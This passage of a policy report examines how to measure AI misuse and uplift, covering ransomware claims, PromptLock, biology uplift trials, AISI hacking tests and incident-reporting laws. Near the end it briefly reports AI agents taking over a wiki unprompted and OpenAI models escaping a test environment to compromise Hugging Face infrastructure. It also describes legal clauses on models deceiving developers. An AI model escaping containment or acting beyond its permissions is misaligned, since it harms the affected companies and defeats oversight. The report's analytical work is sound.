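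Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's further argument that companies that investigate break-ins find attackers getting in by familiar routes, such as stolen passwords and devices that nobody has updated. That finding is good evidence against a sudden change in how attacks begin, but weaker evidence about AI's role in the rest of an attack, because a gang that enters with a stolen password may still have used a model to write its malware.

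Critics also alleged a conflict of interest, though the case against the figure depends on the arithmetic and the missing evidence. The title page showed that two of the four authors worked for Safe Security. According to Techzine, observers pointed out that two MIT professors also sat on the company's board and that the company was funding the collaboration. The paper recommends using AI to quantify a company's cyber risk and cites a post on Safe Security's blog in support.

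MIT Sloan took the paper down, posted a notice that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", and gave the blog post a more neutral title. Siegel told reporters that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. These claims were much more modest than the paper's, which included a measurement to two decimal places. Any revision has been slow to appear. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (2025), the research group behind the paper, mentioned neither the paper nor an update in its newsletter for the last quarter of that year.

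Beaumont went too far in the other direction by writing that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker whom the firm caught in a customer's network in May 2026. The attacker had about a dozen AI agents writing malware and testing it against three security products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and more than 70 ways to avoid detection, and the attacker later used these to deploy ransomware and steal data.

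Sophos observed the agents at work, which is far better evidence than a gang's reputation. The firm judged that the techniques were old but that AI had cut weeks of trial and error to days. This uplift in speed is plausible, but Sophos's assessment does not establish whether the same attacker would have succeeded a few weeks later without AI.

### What a security firm sees on its customers' computers

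Vendors can also make AI misuse look rarer than their evidence supports. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), researchers at Unit 42, the research arm of the security software company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some link to AI. They searched for these samples in records from customers' computers and found 12. Most of the rest were demonstrations, tests of security products, or ordinary malware with an AI company's name attached.

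This is a reason not to count samples in public collections as attacks. The researchers deliberately used broad criteria, and even included programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency and merely had "ChatGPT" in the filename. Most of the 12 were versions of FunkSec's ransomware, but one file was included because it arrived alongside lures that used AI branding.

The data do not fully support the researchers' conclusion that about 97 per cent of the samples exist only in test environments and public collections, because they searched the records of one company's customers, and a criminal may have used the same file on somebody else. The age of the data is a bigger problem. The title is dated August 2026, but the records end in June 2025, before the GTG-1002 espionage campaign and well before the attack that Sophos observed.

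A search for files will also miss many uses of AI. If a gang has a model choose its targets or write its emails, the victim's computer may contain no AI-related file. Even when there is a file, it can be unclear whether a model wrote it. Unit 42 takes seven versions of FunkSec's software in six days as a sign that a model helped, but a programmer can easily work that fast without one.

Unit 42's conclusion suits Palo Alto Networks, which reports that its products blocked every sample sent to a customer. Vendors can sell products by describing a frightening threat or by showing that they have it under control, so an official can't assume they always exaggerate in the same direction.

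### PromptLock

In August 2025 ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Its researchers had found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking.

PromptLock uses a language model to write its harmful code while it runs, whereas ordinary ransomware carries that code with it. The main program contains written instructions, which it sends to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model writes short scripts that list the victim's files, inspect them, copy some out and encrypt them. PromptLock runs each script and returns a log to the model, which corrects the script if it failed. If the operator runs the model on a private computer, OpenAI would have no record of the requests. ESET's only evidence of PromptLock was the files on VirusTotal.

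ESET said it hadn't seen PromptLock in any real attack and thought it was a proof of concept or an unfinished program. One clue was that the bitcoin address in the code belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, so a victim's ransom would not have reached the attacker. However, in its press release, ESET followed this caveat by stating that "the threat it represents is very real".

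On 3 September ESET added a note to its announcement after Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and colleagues contacted the firm to say that their own prototype closely resembled PromptLock. They had built the prototype for an academic study, to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack for someone who couldn't program. The university's engineering school, NYU Tandon, wrote in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* that PromptLock "was not actual malware", but ESET maintained in its note that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

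Both descriptions are defensible, because the program could encrypt files but nobody had used it against a victim. ESET hadn't claimed that criminals were using AI-powered ransomware, and anyone who inferred this from its announcement was wrong. It is still true that a freely available model could write and repair the scripts for the main steps of an attack. But the prototype didn't show that criminals would gain much from this, since ordinary ransomware already encrypts files reliably. A beginner might gain more than an established gang, which can write or buy what it needs.

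The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) correctly labels the event an "AI hazard". The language model used by the OECD's monitor had labelled three of the five articles as hazards and two as incidents, and the monitor adopts the majority label. If the model had labelled one more article as an incident, the monitor would have recorded a university experiment as a harm. One of the two articles labelled as incidents was a South African broadcaster's item about the "first ever" AI-powered ransomware, dated three days after ESET's note.

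### Whose intention caused the harm

PromptLock's authors meant no harm, and a reader can only see that by asking who intended what. Hoffmann, a researcher at CSET, the Georgetown research centre behind the early severity scale, has built a classification around that question. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and derived six ways in which AI leads to harm:

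| Mechanism | What causes the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer built the system to do harm | An app that makes fake nude pictures |
| Misuse | A user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions | Forum users faking celebrities' voices to spread hate |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker interferes with the system | Prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards |
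| AI failure | The system makes errors or is biased | A faulty calculation that cut disabled people's care |
| Failure of human oversight | People don't catch or overrule the system's mistakes | Britain cancelling visas over a flawed voice test |
| Integration harm | A working system doesn't suit its setting | Scheduling software that made baristas' hours erratic |

A case counts only if there is a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm. The ransomware paper showed no such link for most of its 2,272 attacks, so those attacks would not have counted.

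Hoffmann defines "misuse" more narrowly than this report has so far, where it means any intentional use of AI to do harm. A teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate is misusing AI in the broad sense, but Hoffmann would class the case as harm by design if the app was built for that purpose. The distinction is useful to officials because a ban on such apps would reach their developers, but banning a general voice cloner with many honest users would make little sense.

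To check the scheme, Hoffmann applied it to a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures were the largest category, with 89. In 48 cases, public reports didn't identify the system the offender had used, so it was impossible to tell harm by design, where the developer shares the user's intention, from misuse. One incident can involve several mechanisms. In borderline cases, Hoffmann assumes the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise, which is fair to developers but may understate deliberate harm.

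The scheme doesn't grade severity or estimate what would have happened without AI. Hoffmann nevertheless concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with model capability, because many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. The cases show that simple systems can do serious harm, but they can't establish how risk varies with capability, because simple systems have been in use for longer and in more places, and the sample has no measure of exposure.

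### Deepfakes in elections

Forecasts about elections are easier to check than most claims about AI misuse, because elections have dates and results. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey of about 1,500 experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. The accompanying report linked this risk to AI and to the many elections due in those years. Much of the public discussion focused on deepfakes.

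Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections around the world for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. WIRED magazine had collected the cases. In 39 of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from their government.

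For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, would cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also found that one video in the collection featured a hired actor and wasn't AI-generated.

Few reviews of AI misuse address this counterfactual question so directly. The answer is good evidence that the deceivers didn't need AI for these fakes, but weaker evidence that AI made no difference. Someone who would never spend $300 and a day on a fake video might make one in a few minutes for free. AI may also let one person make hundreds of fakes, which the cost of making a single fake without AI doesn't capture.

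In May 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reported signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections they had examined since January 2023. They found no clear change in the results compared with what polls had predicted. They later counted 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during Britain's general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. After the US presidential election, they found no evidence that AI-generated content had changed the result, but they thought it had inflamed political debate.

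Comparing results with polls can detect only a large effect. A fake that moved one voter in 200 could decide a close race, but its effect would be smaller than the ordinary error of polling. These reviews are strong evidence against the prediction that deepfakes would visibly overturn elections in 2024, but they don't refute the experts' ranking, which covered all false information, whether or not it was made with AI.

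A 2025 case was more alarming than most earlier ones. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October, a deepfake news bulletin appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63 per cent of the vote, so the video evidently had little effect on the result, but in a close contest it could have kept enough of her supporters at home to change the result. Voice and video tools have also improved since 2024, so the lack of a visible effect on that year's elections offers limited reassurance about later ones.

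### Which harms make the news, and which corrections do

Most of these sources depend on journalists at some point, so journalists' choices affect what officials hear about. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database over-represents cases that attract attention or fit a current debate. Deliberate misuse, especially of chatbots and image generators, may therefore look more common relative to other harms than it is. A crime committed with a cloned voice is more newsworthy than software that gives a barista unpredictable shifts. Some harms, such as the effect of heavy AI use on education, rarely happen as a single event that a reporter could cover.

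This is a judgement about how news works, and the size of the bias is unknown. Measuring it would require a count of harms that didn't rely on the press. Despite the bias, AI failures were the largest category in Hoffmann's sample.

Coverage also affects how long a mistake persists. In December 2025, three months after learning that PromptLock was a university prototype, ESET wrote in the foreword to its half-yearly report that AI-powered malware had "moved from theory to reality" with PromptLock's discovery. The foreword didn't mention the university origin, though a later chapter explained it clearly.

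Digital Watch's *AI malware emerges as major cybersecurity threat*, a summary on a digital policy site, followed the foreword's version. It named PromptLock as an example of malware that was "now an active threat" and said such malware was targeting systems globally. Attackers had not used PromptLock, but ESET's chapter listed two other programs that used AI during real attacks. One of them, PromptSteal, queries a language model for commands to collect a victim's documents, and Ukrainian investigators linked it to a Russian-aligned espionage group.

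The ransomware figure, like the number in the headlines about NCMEC's AI-related reports, was simple, but the correction needed explaining. TechRadar had reported that only 20 per cent of ransomware was not powered by AI. When MIT Sloan withdrew the paper, the same TechRadar journalist covered the story and noted that "several outlets" had cited the figure. According to Pixel Envy, the new article didn't mention that TechRadar was one of them, and the old article still carried no correction.

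## Experiments that estimate what AI added

Investigators can't observe how a crime would have gone without the AI, so they have to estimate this from the offender's earlier work, from similar offenders who had no AI, or from experiments in which researchers give AI to some people and not to others. A randomised experiment is usually the best of these, because chance decides who gets the AI and the two groups should otherwise be alike. But it measures the average effect on a group of volunteers, while an official is often reading about a single offender.

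### Choosing a baseline

Measured in harm, uplift is the harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. For the hypothetical voice-cloning gang, it was $20,000. The expected harm can be an average over several possibilities. If the gang had an even chance of taking $60,000 or $100,000 by older methods, the uplift is still $20,000, even though there is a 50 per cent chance that AI made no difference.

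"Without it" also needs a definition. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people who attempt some difficult task with a new AI model succeed 20 per cent of the time. The uplift depends on what they would have used instead:

| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Uplift from the new model | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1% | 19 points | Very few, since most offenders have the internet |
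| Search engine | 8% | 12 points | Do AI models as a class add to the danger? |
| Older model | 14% | 6 points | Does this release need stronger safeguards than the last? |
| Freely downloadable model | 17% | 3 points | Would restricting the new model achieve much? |

A company could truthfully report an uplift of 3 points and a critic an uplift of 19 for the same model.

The baseline set by downloadable models rises quickly. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that two recent downloadable models performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months. A new closed model may therefore give a hacker much more help than any downloadable model when it is released, but only a little more half a year later.

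### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for working out what a model adds to an existing danger. The steps are meant for open models, which anyone can download and the developer can't take back.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
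3. Describe the defences that exist already, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning what the models add once the existing risk and defences are taken into account.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps with AI of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The third step is easy to forget. An email filter may stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it, so an experiment that shows AI-written messages directly to volunteers could overstate the number of extra victims.

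Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two threats, one of which was fake sexual images. People had long made these with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But users could adapt open models to depict a specific person, which made it easy for non-experts to create the images. There were documented victims, and defences looked difficult because the software runs on an ordinary laptop or phone. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable.

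The risk added by open AI models was judged low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used automatic tools for years, defenders could use AI too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models.

That second judgement is now almost three years old and needs redoing. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency linked the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. These attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, so they don't directly contradict a judgement about finding new ones. But Kapoor and colleagues explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically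 change the balance between attackers and defenders, and that assumption needs checking again.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They consider an incomplete study too little evidence on its own that open models increased the danger, but they don't regard it as wrong.

An official can adapt the steps to a single incident by asking what the offender could already do, which defences the victim had, and what the AI added. The framework doesn't supply the number for the fourth step or weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

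### Trials in biology

Biology is an obvious subject for experiments because waiting to learn about uplift from real attacks would be dangerous. Early results were fairly reassuring. In 2024, Mouton and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, and Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI each compared access to a language model with access to the internet alone. According to Kapoor and colleagues, neither study found a significant increase in access to the information an attacker would need, and information may not be the main obstacle. Both studies tested planning and research, not practical work, and the models they used are long out of date.

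*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 people had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

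The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting completions by three-quarters to AI multiplying them by 2.6. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

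The result is this imprecise because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues' other measurements point towards a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.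 Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result from tasks done at a computer. They gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three, although the experts had at most half an hour per question.

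Zhang and colleagues used a weaker design than the laboratory trial's. They assigned 47 participants at random, but the other ten alternated between working with AI and without it. A few participants also found some of the test questions online.

The overall ratio of 4.16 is also hard to interpret. It is unlikely to be a simple ratio of scores, because the largest improvement on any one test was about fourfold. It may be a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. If the internet group had answered 20 per cent of questions correctly, multiplying its score by 4.16 would give 83 per cent, but multiplying its odds by 4.16 would give a score of only 51 per cent.

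Even so, the gap between the two trials is too large for that to explain. The most likely reason is that they measured different skills. A novice can copy a correct answer from a chatbot into a form, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. Both trials used models from around mid-2025, so an official who reads that AI makes novices four times better at biology should ask whether the novices were answering questions or doing experiments.

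AI companies run similar trials before they release models. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift among novices in tasks about acquiring biological weapons, and these results contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier uplift studies had very small samples, such as eight to ten people.

When interpreting a trial, the burden of proof matters as much as the sample. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. Hong and colleagues' main result couldn't rule it out either, since the interval reaches 2.62. A newspaper could accurately report that their trial found no significant effect, and a company could cite it as a reason for caution.

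### From a group to a single case

Suppose a trial finds a risk ratio of 1.5. Of every 100 people who attempt something without AI, 10 succeed, and of every 100 who attempt it with AI, 15 succeed. Five of those 15 successes are extra, which is one third. Epidemiologists call this share the excess fraction and calculate it from the risk ratio (RR):

excess fraction = (RR − 1) / RR = (1.5 − 1) / 1.5 = 1/3

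An official who knows only that a successful attacker used AI could start with an estimate of one third for the chance that the attack would have failed without it. This estimate is more informative than the yes-or-no answer of a but-for test, but it depends on several assumptions.

The ratio has to reflect what AI caused. If skilled criminals adopt AI first, a simple comparison of users with non-users will overstate AI's effect, because the users were already more skilled. Random assignment solves that problem within a trial, but the result applies to a real attacker only if they resemble the participants and have a similar task, model and set of alternatives.

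The formula also assumes that AI never makes anyone fail. If AI misleads some people, the excess fraction is only a minimum estimate of the share of successes that needed AI. Suppose that a model's bad advice causes two of the ten attempts that would have succeeded without AI to fail, while its good advice makes seven others succeed. The total is still 15 and the ratio still 1.5, but seven of the 15 successes, or 47 per cent, needed AI. This is a realistic concern because the models in the laboratory trial often gave wrong answers in one of the tasks.

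A trial also doesn't show how many people AI encourages to try, since the researchers recruit the participants and pay them to attempt the task. If AI raised the number of attempts by 20 per cent and made each one 1.5 times as likely to succeed, there would be 1.8 times as many successes, and the excess fraction would then be 44 per cent.

Estimates from real data may be very imprecise. Hong and colleagues' pooled ratio of 1.42 gives an excess fraction of 30 per cent, but the top of their range gives 62 per cent and the bottom gives a negative number. A negative number can't be a probability, and means only that there may be no excess.

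Finally, the formula can miss harm that AI only brought forward. For example, 15 people in each group might succeed within a year, those with AI in March and those without it in September. At the end of the year the ratio would be 1 and the excess fraction zero, even though every success in the AI group came six months earlier. In June, there would have been 15 successes against none, and the excess fraction would have been 100 per cent. The six days that AI saved in growing cells are a small real example.

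An earlier date matters more for some harms than for others. Someone who loses $5,000 to fraud in March instead of September has lost about the same amount. But if an attack in March exploits a weakness that a hospital would have fixed in June, the same attack in September would have failed.

### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. The explosion slightly injured seven people and did almost no damage to the hotel. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). He had asked it about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

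Las Vegas Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of generative AI a "game-changer". He also said it was the first incident he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device (MPR News, 2025). According to an article in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information "already publicly available on the internet" and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

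McMahill's second remark is about novelty, and the first case of its kind can involve very little uplift. Calling AI a game-changer would require knowing what its answers contributed. A commentary in Fortune (2025) noted that the public then had some idea of what Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT but not of the answers he received.

OpenAI's reply in effect uses a search engine as the baseline. That is sensible, but the information being online doesn't establish that there was no uplift. That would also require that Livelsberger would have looked for the information, found it, understood it and acted on it in the same way without ChatGPT. This seems likely, because he was an experienced soldier who had deployed twice to Afghanistan, and a question about fireworks law is an ordinary web search. On the published facts, ChatGPT probably saved him some time, and the expected harm without it was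 about the same as the harm that occurred. Confidence in that estimate should be moderate at best, because it relies partly on OpenAI's description of its own product's answers.

"It was available elsewhere" is generally a poor argument. Zhang and colleagues' control group had internet access and plenty of time but still did far worse than the group with AI. Public information can be hard to find, understand or trust. The Fortune commentary made a similar point, that chatbots make information much easier to get. But the laboratory trial is a reason not to assume that everyone who consulted a model gained from it.

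Neither trial's ratio applies to Livelsberger, who was not a novice attempting laboratory work. Researchers could learn more from a small experiment that gives his questions to people with similar training, half using ChatGPT and half using only a search engine, and compares their answers and the time taken. Investigators could also check the order of events to see whether any of ChatGPT's answers changed his plan or solved a problem that had stopped him. If one did, the estimate of uplift should rise.

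### How quickly estimates expire

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best AI models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every eight months, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. Three months later it cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then beat that trend as well. Over a year, tasks would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and almost six times as long at the second.

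In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. The institute couldn't say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*). That caution was out of date by December, because other models had by then broken into a much harder network.

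Trials with people take longer than tests of models, so their results are older when they appear. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. They advise against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do, partly because models will improve and people will get better at using them. Models' scores on hacking tests don't measure how much laboratory uplift has changed since then, but they are a good reason not to assume it has stayed the same.

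An estimate of uplift can also become too high over time. If a downloadable model catches up with a closed one, the closed model's uplift over the downloadable model falls to zero, even though the closed model is as dangerous as before. Any figure for uplift therefore needs a date, a model and a baseline.

### The Zero Energy tests

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far, which it had spent five months building. The network followed many recommended security practices and, unlike AISI's earlier ones, had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

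| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports the run counts in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* and quotes AISI's chief executive as saying that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Twelve successes in 12 runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about three in four, but even that would be a large increase from zero. Price also matters. A consultant who charged $100 an hour and worked as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $1,540.

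Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, this is a very large increase in capability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by another tester, Irregular, also reports a sharp but less complete rise between the two models. On tests that use real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group.

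The harm from hacking depends on how many people attack, how often they try, how likely they are to get past their victims' actual defences, and how much each success harms the victim. Zero Energy provides evidence only about the likelihood of getting past defences, and only for one network, so the AISI result is not an estimate of how much AI increases harm.

That network was easier to attack than a real one in some respects. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team or AI system responding to the attack. One set of Windows protections was switched off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. AISI thought that better supporting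 software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the models' results. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which an official would need to know to grade a case of misuse.

It is just as uncertain who could use such a model. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which an ordinary customer would have to get around. A criminal could instead wait for a downloadable equivalent. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so if the lag of four to seven months still held, a downloadable model would match it between March and June 2027. But AISI had warned in its earlier study that the lag didn't predict whether open models would repeat even the jumps in capability seen that spring.

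Evidence from real attacks has also changed quickly. On 3 November the NCSC's head warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AI was helping people find far more software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The two statements are compatible because the later attacks used old weaknesses and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Organisations could have blocked those attacks by fixing known problems, but Zero Energy's designers had already fixed many such problems and the Astra models still got in.

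## How severity thresholds perform in law and in other fields

A company that learns of serious harm linked to its AI may have only days to decide whether it must tell a government, too little time for an uplift trial, which takes months. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each set a severity threshold at which the duty to report begins. Officials never hear of some serious cases if the threshold is too high, and have to find the serious ones among many trivial reports if it is too low.

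### What companies must report

The AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can comply with Article 55. The two state laws cover frontier models, which California defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

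The Article 73 deadlines come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The California deadlines come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. The New York deadlines come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Duty | Who reports | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 in practice |
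| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | Providers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | August 2025 |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

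Paper and practice differ in the first row because of an amendment that the EU adopted in July 2026. The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027 for systems listed by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. It does not change Article 73 or the definition of a serious incident, but Article 73 will cover few or no systems until the classification rules apply. The amendment also sends some future reports to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities, mainly when one company built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model.

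The clauses differ in whether harm must already have happened and in how well they fit misuse:

| Trigger | Must harm have happened? | Could misuse meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: death or serious harm to health | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act: breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights | The breach is enough | Yes |
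| AI Act: serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53: theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights | Yes, death or bodily injury | Yes |
| SB 53: harm from a "catastrophic risk" | Yes | Yes, in some forms |
| SB 53: loss of control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury | Rarely |
| SB 53: a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test | No, but catastrophic risk must rise materially | Rarely |

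Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

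That last condition excludes much of the misuse in company threat reports. The GTG-1002 campaign would probably have fallen outside SB 53 even if it had caused $1 billion in losses, because people made the main decisions. The clause on deception wouldn't have applied either, because it covers models that deceive their developers, and in this campaign the users deceived the model.

The Arup fraud would probably not have fallen under any clause in the table. A $25 million loss could well count as "serious harm to property", but a deepfake tool is unlikely to be a high-risk system or a model with systemic risk, and California's threshold for property damage is 40 times that amount.

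SB 53 contains a counterfactual test, which is rare in a reporting law. A risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The comparison is with a world without general-purpose AI, so a company can't excuse its model's answer by showing that a rival's model would have given the same one. But the exclusion depends only on whether the information was accessible, not on whether the user could have found and applied it without AI.

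New York's final law mostly follows California's wording. The version signed in December 2025 also required a report when a developer reasonably believed an incident had occurred, whereas California's duty covered only incidents that had definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The lower standard of proof would matter for misuse, because companies seldom see what happens to the victims. According to IRMI, which publishes insurance guidance, New York's reporting form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. California requires the same four items, and neither state requires a grade of severity, an estimate of what AI added, or a statement of confidence. A state official who receives a report would have to work these out from the description.

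### Reports above the line

Companies sometimes report events that may not meet the threshold. In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after its AI agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and no property was obviously seriously harmed. The Commission didn't disclose which provision OpenAI had filed under. This wasn't misuse, since nobody had told the agents to do it, but it suggests that official counts of serious incident reports may include events that weren't serious incidents.

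The Code of Practice makes such caution easier by stating that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". According to Hennis, it also mentions near misses in three places, although the AI Act never does. Companies that sign the Code must consider near misses when they identify risks, and in some cases must reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. They don't have to report each near miss to the AI Office.

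In a more harmful case in July of that year, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. Four months after the Hugging Face incident, the Commission was still asking for basic facts needed to grade severity.

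### A test on ten incidents

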